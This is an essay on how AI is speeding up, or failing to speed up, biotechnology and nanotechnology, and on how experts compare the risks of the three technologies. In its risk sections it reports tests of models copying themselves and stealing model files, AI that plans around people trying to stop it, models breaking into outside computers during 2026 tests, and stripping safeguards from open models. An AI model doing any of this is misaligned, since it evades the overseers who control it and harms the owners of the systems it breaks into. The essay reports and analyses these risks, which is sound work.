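Suppose thinking takes up half the time in a ten-year project. With AI that thinks ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 years, and with infinitely fast AI it still takes five. Faster thinking can make the whole project ten times as fast only if thinking took up at least 90% of the original time. The same kind of bottleneck limits growth when AI can do only some of an economy's work.

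Amodei's answer is to run many projects at once. Each would still take years, but results would arrive far more often. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a hundred times as many projects would need many more laboratories, animals and patients. AI would have to avoid most of the failures, which use up most of these resources today.

Clinical trials cause the longest delay. Amodei argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. He is partly right, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. However, researchers also use trials to check for harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, they must treat about 30,000 people, however well the drug works. A trial of an anti-ageing drug must also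 last long enough for people to age, unless researchers find an early biological sign that reliably predicts the result.

### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, is the best test so far of what happens when a hard piece of scientific thinking becomes almost effortless. In a blind competition in 2020, it predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which Kellogg Insight describes as a 1,500-fold increase over the number that laboratories had characterised in decades.

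Hill and Stein (2026) examined what structural biologists did after July 2021, when hundreds of thousands of these predictions became available almost overnight. The biologists kept determining structures by experiment at nearly the same rate, although the predictions could have replaced some experiments or helped them do more. There is also little sign that they switched to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

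Researchers did change how they worked. To turn X-ray measurements of a crystal into a structure, they usually start from a rough guess at the shape. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, the chance that they started from such a guess rose by 21 percentage points for proteins with no known relative. By the end of the study, more than half of the structures for these proteins started from an AlphaFold prediction.

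Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures. It had support from Google DeepMind but kept control of the methods and the report. This finding is compatible with Hill and Stein's result for the whole field, because it covers only the researchers who took up the tool, who may have been more productive or better funded anyway. Hill and Stein's result is the better guide to whether the field sped up.

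AlphaFold has had a clearer effect on what biologists study than on medicine. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* covers 248,191 papers that use knowledge of protein structures, and reports that human genes few people had studied have received more attention since 2021. Google DeepMind (2025) points out that research linked to AlphaFold 2 is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles as typical work in structural biology, but a breakthrough should be expected to outperform typical work. When Innovation Growth Lab also compared AlphaFold with other leading methods in the field, it found only a "moderate and mixed" effect on patents, clinical articles and research into disease.

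This shows that a field can carry on at nearly the same pace after its most famous problem is solved. Not knowing proteins' shapes was only one of the things slowing this field down. It doesn't show that AlphaFold will have little medical effect, because five years is a short time in which to look for new drugs.

### Designed genomes and drugs

AI can also design biological molecules that don't exist in nature. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University described complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They generated the genomes with Evo, a model trained on DNA much as a chatbot is trained on text. The team built about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Each genome is about 5,400 letters long, compared with 4.6 million for a common gut bacterium and 3 billion for a person, so designing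 an organism would be a large step further.

A success rate of one in twenty is useful if each test is cheap. Collison, in *Arc Discoveries*, reports success rates of up to 22% for Germinal, the institute's program for designing antibodies, so a laboratory might need to test a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. This saves laboratory work as well as thought, and the formula above leaves it out.

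AI has affected trials in patients less. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of AI-discovered molecules. Of the 24 that had finished phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate of roughly half. Of the ten that had finished phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, four succeeded, about the usual rate for that phase. Ten is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, since AI can design molecules that behave well in the body, while drugs often fail in phase 2 because researchers have misunderstood the disease.

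The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug against a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 people, the 18 on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule, but the trial results came out more than four years later, in June 2025. The company still had to run larger trials.

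Anthropic now develops drugs itself. In July 2026 it bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company whose founder used the chatbot Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. Claude's part included summarising a 341-page report on 113 antibody designs in under eight minutes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026). Getting an antibody for a rare muscular dystrophy to work in mice took less than 18 months, but the evidence that it works is thin. Seven treated mice had nearly twice the grip strength of four untreated ones, but the researchers assigned treatment by litter instead of at random. They also tested the treated mice at least 126 days after the untreated ones, and the colony was moved in between.

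The team also examined six of Claude's mistakes, at least three of which had reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. Two went unnoticed for more than four days. AI's work therefore still needs checking, which takes people's time. According to Infobae, Anthropic holds that the obstacles to faster drug development are spread over the whole process, not just the design of molecules. That is a reason to use AI at every stage, but also a reason to doubt that better designs alone will bring medicines much sooner.

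### A disputed discovery

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, claimed a result closer to what Amodei had predicted. Anthropic had asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*, about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidates and kept the 20 most promising. One copy noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to an enzyme's gene in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern looked like CRISPR, and laboratory tests by Anthropic's scientists supported the idea that it was part of a distinct system.

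Nobody knows what the system does. Other researchers had already identified the enzyme, so the claimed novelty is in the repeats and a second protein of unknown function. Feng Zhang, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that the discovery was essentially his own unpublished finding. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, including drafts and analyses he had put into a private account. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he suggests that either his work somehow got into the model's training or Anthropic's scientists gave the search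 more knowledge and direction than the company admitted. He thinks the second explanation is more plausible, and says he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his work.

Scientists also often make the same discovery independently. In a blog post quoted by Scripps News, Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists, so experts were guiding the search. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI can choose good questions by itself, but much better evidence that it can search cheaply. Claude used about 210 million tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure and charge for use, which would cost about $5,000 at $25 per million. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for a similar analysis.

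The company's next result, in November 2026, also needed a lot of laboratory work. It concerned vaults, which are hollow protein barrels. Animal cells contain thousands of them, and nobody knows why. Claude helped search 15 billion proteins and found likely relatives of the vault protein in many groups of bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. The team got bacteria to make 15 of these relatives, and seven formed particles that looked like vaults. Thomas reports in *Des chercheurs ont utilisé Claude pour cartographier une structure cellulaire en 3D* that closer imaging confirmed four, and that a laboratory protocol Claude proposed delayed the project by two weeks.

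Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search result, because earlier research had pointed to such proteins in bacteria. In Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), he says the real advance was proving experimentally that the proteins form particles. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults in 1986 and now advises the project, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money.

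### Novices in the laboratory

In all of these projects, experts did or directed the experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices working without experts. The study was mainly concerned with misuse, but it also tests whether a lack of knowledge is what keeps people from doing laboratory work.

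The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had to work out how to do five tasks, such as keeping human cells alive and producing a harmless virus of the sort used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

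Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it more than two and a half times. Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that could just about be due to chance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

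AI helped most when people needed step-by-step instructions. In the DNA assembly task, the AI group placed its orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to do the physical work.

The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may avoid mistakes like the wrong sequences. Better models would help less with clumsy lab work, for which the obvious remedy is robots. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside cells and cut the cost of one protein by 40%. That task was repetitive, which suits machines, but Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told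 Scripps News that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

### Materials and molecular machines

AI has done less for nanotechnology, or at least less that later checks have confirmed. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME program had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The same month, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the software had misread the X-ray measurements used to identify them. Prediction and synthesis were both quick, but people had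 to find the errors afterwards.

The lipid nanoparticles in mRNA vaccines are a better example. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested about 3,000 recipes for them and trained a model called COMET on the results. COMET then predicted new recipes that delivered mRNA into cells better than those in its training data. The model needed the first 3,000 tests for training, so it saves work only in later testing.

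AI has also advanced Drexler's protein route to molecular machines. He expected engineers to design proteins that do mechanical and chemical jobs, and they now do so routinely. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes an AI-designed protein that binds to DNA and cuts it. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed enzymes from scratch that carry out a multi-step reaction, though much more slowly than the best natural enzymes. These proteins all work in water, as Smalley thought such molecular machines would have to.

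AI mainly offers better simulation for the dry nanofactory that Drexler preferred. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces between atoms in molecules. Models trained on such data can estimate these forces up to 10,000 times as fast as the standard method. They could help test Smalley's claim that pushing molecules together mostly produces the wrong reaction, since calculations can address part of that claim. But simulation can't supply the first machine a nanofactory needs, which must place molecules precisely enough to build the second.

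Chipmaking has more money to spend on AI than any other part of nanotechnology, but the benefit there is disputed too. In 2021 Google researchers reported that their AI could lay out the blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce this and found that older methods did just as well or better. Google replied that Kahng's team hadn't trained the system properly first. Even if Google is right, AI shortens only one stage of design. A factory still takes about three months to turn a blank wafer into advanced chips, and building the factory takes several years.

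### Dependence in both directions

AlphaFold's training depended on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured and put in a public archive since 1971. At the commonly quoted average of $100,000 each, they cost about $17 billion. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, credits this open sharing with laying the foundation for later work on prediction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists the growth of biological data as one of three causes of progress, along with computing power and better learning algorithms. Both Evo and Anthropic's enzyme search relied on cheap DNA sequencing, itself a product of biotechnology.

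The supply of data isn't guaranteed. Cockburn and colleagues warned that companies with large private collections of data would have good reason not to share them, which would slow everyone else's research. Finkelstein expects Mestre's complaint about what happened to his unpublished results to make many scientists hesitate before putting their own into an AI company's product, whether or not he is right.

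AI depends even more heavily on nanotechnology than on biotechnology, because even a chatbot that has no use for protein structures needs nanoscale chips. Chipmakers print the finest features on these chips using ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that do it. Biotechnology, by contrast, grew for more than forty years with little help from AI and could continue without it, though more slowly.

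It is more sensible to judge AI's effect on a field by how much slower the field would be without it than to credit AI with every drug it helps to design. By the second standard, nanotechnology would also deserve credit for those drugs, because it is used to make the chips AI runs on. Without AI, searching databases and designing proteins would already be much slower, but getting a new medicine to patients would so far be only a little slower, since most of the time goes on experiments and trials that AI has barely shortened.

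## How dangerous each technology could become

The worst harms that people fear from AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology haven't happened, so the evidence about danger is thinner than the evidence about speed or breadth. Much of the debate still follows the argument that Joy made in 2000, which has three premises:

1. Engineered organisms, nanoscale machines and robots can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one replicator can become many.
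2. Knowledge alone is enough to make them. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large.
3. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to do harm on a scale that once took a state.

Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He expected little restraint, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories. He thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers would likely come within 20 years, but that time has passed and no one has built one. He also thought it would be only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that could make evolved copies of itself.

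### Which of them copy themselves

Organisms copy themselves, and an influenza epidemic in 1977 suggests how far copying can magnify a small mistake. The strain was almost identical to one that had circulated around 1950, which is why many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By some estimates it killed several hundred thousand people. But most engineered organisms would spread poorly. For example, a bacterium that makes human insulin uses energy to make a protein it can't use, so its wild relatives would soon outgrow it.

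Today's nanotechnology doesn't copy itself. Long carbon nanotubes can inflame the tissue of mice much as asbestos does, which is a good reason to protect the people who handle them. But the hazard grows only as fast as factories make the nanotubes.

No robot can build another robot from raw materials either. Software can copy itself, but Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, regarded this as a nuisance that would at worst take down a network. Far more depends on networks now. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that spread by itself between computers, reached more than 200,000 of them, and English hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

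An AI model is a file, so a computer can copy it exactly. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could do each of the steps needed to copy themselves without help. The best models could rent computers and steal model files from weakly protected systems, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running. Models have improved a great deal since then.

### Whether knowledge is enough

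Joy's second premise is closest to true for biotechnology. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University reported that they had made poliovirus from its published sequence with mail-order DNA. They needed no rare material, but they were expert virologists with a good laboratory.

Groups without that experience have had much less success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. It turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, which suggests that the work was hard even for a state.

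AI could supply some of the missing experience, although it made no clear difference to how many novices completed the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. In a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match expert teams at troubleshooting virology experiments. Most of the specialists didn't expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests in 2025 found that a model already had.

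Knowledge alone is far from enough to build a leading AI model, which also takes a large data centre and a great deal of money. But once a developer publishes a model, anyone with suitable computers can run it and remove many of its safeguards, so a small group can use a model it lacked the resources to build. The premise that knowledge alone is enough also fails for molecular manufacturing, because nobody has the knowledge.

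Joy's conclusion about small groups is therefore most plausible for engineered pathogens, but even there "knowledge" has to include skills that people learn by working in a laboratory. It is also plausible for AI if someone else has already done the expensive part.

### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) object in *Don't Count Society Out* that Joy left society out. They accuse him of "tunnel vision", by which they mean extending a technology's path into the future as if nothing else could change it. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer used the same kind of reasoning to promise household uranium power and family nuclear rockets, and dismissed the remaining problems as "difficulties of detail".

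Their other example is Thomas Malthus, who worried about the self-replication of human beings. He expected population to double every 25 years while food production rose by a fixed amount over the same interval. After 200 years, population would have been 256 (2⁸) times as large, and food production only nine times. In fact, population grew about sixfold in that period. Farming became far more productive, and families in industrial cities had fewer children. Malthus's error also did harm, because nineteenth-century Britain used it to justify its harsh Poor Laws.

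For biotechnology, Brown and Duguid point to the protests against engineered crops. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize turned up where it shouldn't have. This is good evidence that society can restrain companies, which need customers and permits, but a group that wants to start an epidemic needs neither. It may still have to buy DNA from a company, though, and many of these companies check orders for dangerous sequences. The specialists who put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.5% thought that making these checks compulsory, together with safeguards on AI models, could reduce it to about 0.4%.

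Brown and Duguid also argue that nothing replicates on its own. An Australasian seaweed that escaped from aquariums spread over the sea floor off France and California because the habitat suited it and had no predators. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently runs out of them, and human hosts can organise against it by washing their hands, reporting cases and tracing contacts. These limits make extinction less likely, but they are much less reassuring about smaller disasters. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, even though doctors already had a vaccine.

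Brown and Duguid were least successful with AI. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old, and reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had rated the possibility of robots displacing people at zero on a scale from zero to five. Chatbots have since made the point about language out of date. That doesn't show that machines will displace people, but Brown and Duguid had relied on the technology's limits as well as on society's ability to slow it down, and those limits turned out to be temporary.

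### Why "grey goo" lost support

The most famous danger in Joy's essay came from Drexler. In *Engines of Creation*, he imagined a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself in a bottle of chemicals. After ten hours, 36 doublings would produce over 68 billion replicators. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals didn't run out long before then. In the "grey goo" scenario, the replicators don't run out of material because they can feed on living things. Joy quotes Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust in days, and adds that a simple laboratory accident could start it.

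A nanomachine that could copy itself in the wild would be extremely hard to build. It would have to find its own food and energy, break down thousands of different molecules, survive the weather and carry a complete plan of itself, all while being about the size of a bacterium. Brown and Duguid quote Ralph Merkle, who ran simulations of Drexler's designs at Xerox, as saying that it is difficult enough to design a system that copies itself even in a controlled environment.

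The heat that replicators gave off would also limit how fast they could digest the living world undetected. In 2000 the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months. Faster ones would run hotter, and people would notice them sooner. His estimate depends on assumptions about machines that nobody has designed, but it suggests that "days" is far too short.

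The scenario lost credibility mainly because molecular manufacturing turned out not to need free-living replicators, even in theory. According to the Foresight Institute, the early proposals had focused on self-replication because Drexler modelled them on biology. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nanofactories, like those Drexler had described to Smalley, would be simpler and more efficient. One nanofactory could make the parts for another, so production could still grow exponentially. But each would depend on people for purified chemicals, power and instructions, and would stop without them, so it could not escape and survive in the wild.

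So nobody would build a free replicator by accident while developing something useful, though somebody might build one on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler did not claim that physics ruled it out. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that fear of replicators had distracted people from more serious issues, including strategic competition. A nanofactory that can't escape could still make enormous quantities of weapons for its owner. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, concluded the same year that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators.

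### Four properties compared

Joy concentrated on copying, but whether people can stop something also depends on whether it evolves, whether it plans and what materials it needs.

| | Engineered pathogen | Nanofactory (hypothetical) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it copy itself? | Yes, in living hosts | It could build another, with outside supplies | Computers can copy it exactly, and AI can carry out some of the steps |
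| Does it evolve? | Yes, by mutation and selection | Not unless someone designs it to | Not as organisms do, but developers keep changing it |
| Does it plan? | No | No, unless AI runs it | Yes, over increasingly long tasks |
| What does it need? | A laboratory and skill to make it, then only hosts | Purified chemicals, power and a first machine that nobody has | Advanced chips and electricity, and far more of both for training |

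Evolution makes a pathogen hard to control, because a mutation can get it past a vaccine or a drug. It also makes a pathogen an unreliable weapon, because selection favours strains that spread, whatever their maker wanted. A machine needn't evolve. Designers could scramble a nanofactory's instructions so that a single copying error would make the whole set useless, leaving no working variants for natural selection to favour.

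The ability to plan could make AI harder to defend against. An AI system with a goal could notice that people were trying to stop it and look for another way, whereas influenza can't plan a way around school closures. Current systems plan well enough to make this more than hypothetical, and in 2026 some broke into outside organisations' computers during tests.

AI is much more limited than a pathogen by the materials it needs. A pathogen can reproduce using what is in any human body, but a large AI model needs a steady supply of power and advanced chips that only a few companies can make. People can also switch off a data centre if they know which one is involved and accept losing its other work. For now, this gives governments a kind of control over AI that they have never had over influenza.

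These properties can also combine. An AI acting to cause harm, or a person with an AI's help, could use a pathogen that copies itself. Some of the danger of AI is also a danger of biotechnology, so adding separate estimates for the two can count the same disaster twice.

### What experts have guessed

When Joy asked how high the extinction risks were, he found few estimates to cite. The philosopher John Leslie had put the chance of extinction at 30% or more, and Ray Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Later estimates were more systematic, but each measured something different.

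Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) used an informal questionnaire to collect estimates from participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. The report doesn't give the number of people who answered. Reason's *The End of Humanity* describes the conference as a series of presentations on how billions of people might die, so the respondents had vivid examples fresh in their minds.

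In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published estimates of the risk of "existential catastrophe" over the next hundred years. The term includes extinction, but also a collapse or tyranny from which humanity never recovers. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) called even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject.

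The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful study, a forecasting tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and had them work in teams, write out their reasons and revise their forecasts. Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. It defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecast for each risk, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the totals.

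The newest figures come from a February 2026 survey of people attending a Summit on Existential Security, mostly leaders in AI safety and extinction risk research. The published answers, from 59 attendees, are about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nanotechnology | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 (median) | Extinction before 2100 | 5% | 2% | Weapons 5%, accident 0.5% | 19% |
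| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | Part of an "other" group at 2% | 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | Not asked | 1% |
| Experts, 2022 (median) | Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% | Lower than AI | Not asked | 6% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure | 25% |

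Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 330 times the superforecasters', and his estimate for AI is 26 times theirs. His broader definition explains some of these differences, but hardly all. The rise in estimates from 19% in 2008 to 25% in 2026 does not show that the danger grew, because a summit on existential security attracts people who already think the risk is high, and disempowerment is easier to imagine than extinction.

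The estimates differ less in ranking than in size. Ord and both groups in the tournament put AI above engineered pathogens, as the 2008 respondents did for extinction. But for disasters that kill at least a million people, the 2008 respondents put engineered pandemics at 30% and AI at 10%. They gave AI a 5% chance of killing a billion people and the same chance of killing everyone, while their figures for pandemics were 10% and 2%. They apparently thought that a pandemic would leave survivors and that a hostile superintelligence would not, which fits the fact that only the superintelligence could plan.

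### Why nanotechnology fell down the lists

In a 2008 ranking of risks, nanotech weapons tied with AI for first place. Bostrom (2009) thought nanotech weapons might be far more destructive than nuclear or biological weapons. *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'* describes a Global Challenges Foundation report that included nanotechnology among 12 risks, mainly because precise manufacturing could make it easy to build large arsenals. By 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask about nanotechnology separately.

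The most likely reason is that AI advanced and molecular manufacturing didn't. Researchers who study a technology's risks need something to examine, and new AI systems appeared every few months while nanofactories existed only as designs. Drexler had also backed away from his grey goo warning, which had been the most memorable scenario for a nanotechnology disaster.

But the tournament counted part of the risk from nanotechnology under AI. When teams listed ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe, they included "nanobots" along with biological and nuclear weapons. If a superintelligent AI designed a working nanofactory and used it to kill people, the forecasters would have counted the deaths under AI. The lack of a separate row for nanotechnology therefore doesn't mean that they put its risk at zero. Ord's 2% doesn't isolate that risk either, because it also covers dystopias, aliens, microbes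 from other planets and radical scientific experiments.

### What the numbers cannot show

There are no past cases of human extinction from which to estimate its likelihood. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to show a trend, and that such a trend would describe today's AI rather than the future systems people fear. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, makes the stronger claim stated in its title.

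The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so it doesn't help us decide whose views to trust. By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July that year.

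This suggests that the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI understates how dangerous they think sufficiently advanced AI would be, since some of them doubted that it would arrive in time. The difference may be modest, though. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. That is still a tenth of Ord's figure, so most of the disagreement must be about what such an AI would do.

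Ranking risks by their estimated probability tends to put an overestimate at the top. Suppose ten threats each have a true chance of 1 in 1,000, and every estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, upwards or downwards at random. At least one estimate will almost certainly be too high, so the top threat will appear to have a chance of 1 in 100. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. It gives some reason to distrust the estimate for whichever risk ranks first, which at present is AI.

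Some of the estimates are also inconsistent or unclear. The 2008 medians give a 5% chance of extinction by nanotech weapons but only 4% by all wars combined, although anyone who used such weapons on that scale would probably be fighting a war. MichaelA couldn't tell which disasters Ord's 10% for "unaligned AI" included. It clearly covers an AI that seizes power for itself, and might also cover one that obeys a tyrant. Those two cases call for different precautions, so a single number for both is of limited use to a government.

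Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). But when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks, they gave the largest share to AI, perhaps because they thought other people were neglecting it.

### Which should come first?

If several dangerous technologies are coming, the order in which they arrive may matter. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, should arrive before molecular manufacturing. A superintelligence could help people build defences against nanotech weapons, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Humanity would also have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whichever came first.

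Let *a* be the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity, *n* the chance that molecular manufacturing does so without a superintelligence to help with defence, and *n′* the chance with its help. The chances of surviving both are

$$(1-a)(1-n') \ \text{if AI comes first, and} \ (1-n)(1-a) \ \text{if nanotechnology does}$$

The factor *1 − a* appears in both probabilities of survival, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and AI should come first whenever *n′* is smaller than *n*. The 2008 respondents gave 5% for each technology. If a superintelligence cut the danger of nanotechnology to 1%, humanity's chance of survival would be 94% with AI first and 90% with nanotechnology first.

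The argument's weak premise is that *a* stays the same whenever superintelligence arrives. If people need time to learn how to control it, hurrying will make it more dangerous. If an early arrival raises *a* from 5% to about 9%, the advantage of developing AI first disappears. At 10%, the chance of survival with AI first falls to 89%. Nobody knows *a* to within a factor of ten, so the argument can't be used to decide how fast to develop superintelligence.

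The argument also gives a reason to hurry only if molecular manufacturing would otherwise arrive soon, and there is no sign of that. Engineered pandemics are a more pressing risk to use in the formula instead of nanotechnology, because the methods already exist. AI could speed up vaccines and detection, which would lower *n′*. But ordinary AI may help people make pathogens long before anyone builds a superintelligence. The biosecurity specialists estimate that this would raise the yearly risk fivefold without added safeguards.

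### How the fields handled public concern

People working in nanotechnology had watched the backlash against genetically engineered crops and feared they would face one too. Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation, recall in The Conversation that groups such as Friends of the Earth disputed claims that nanotechnology was safe, and that extremists carried out a bombing campaign against researchers. Maynard was working on the risks at the time, partly as co-chair of a US government group on health and the environment.

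The United States responded by bringing in many people who knew little about nanotechnology. The National Nanotechnology Initiative convened activists, teachers and social scientists as well as researchers and companies, and a 2003 law made broad participation part of the programme. Maynard and Dudley credit this with helping the field to thrive. They think the government has done the reverse with AI, with the White House consulting chief executives and the Senate hearing mostly from technical experts. They argue that outsiders may not understand how AI works but can often understand how it will affect them.

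Their advice is sensible, but the history doesn't prove that it works. Maynard is judging an effort he helped to lead, and nanotechnology might have escaped a backlash anyway, because its products were mostly coatings, chips and sunscreens, and the version people feared never arrived. Public meetings about nanotechnology could also take place before there was much to regulate, whereas hundreds of millions of people were using AI before most governments had planned such meetings.

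## What separates an agent from an instrument

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Yuval Noah Harari said that AI is "not just another tool" but an agent. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), his reasons were that AI can learn and change by itself and can make decisions by itself. A knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or commit murder. He said AI is a knife that can decide this for itself.

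Harari's reasons for calling AI an agent are much weaker than his image of a knife that chooses its own purpose. A spam filter learns from the mail it sorts, and a car's anti-lock system decides when to release the brakes, yet few people would call either an agent in a sense that should worry a government. To show that AI is like the knife, Harari would need evidence that AI systems choose what to use their abilities for, as well as how to do what someone has asked.

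People use the word "agent" in different ways, which adds to the confusion. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, notes that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have inner experience or much moral responsibility, which doesn't fit well with what philosophers mean by the word. Computer scientists don't agree on a meaning either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from the field. In one from 1997, an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while in one from 1999, agents act "in order to meet their design objectives", so a system could be an agent by the 1999 definition and still be entirely an instrument.

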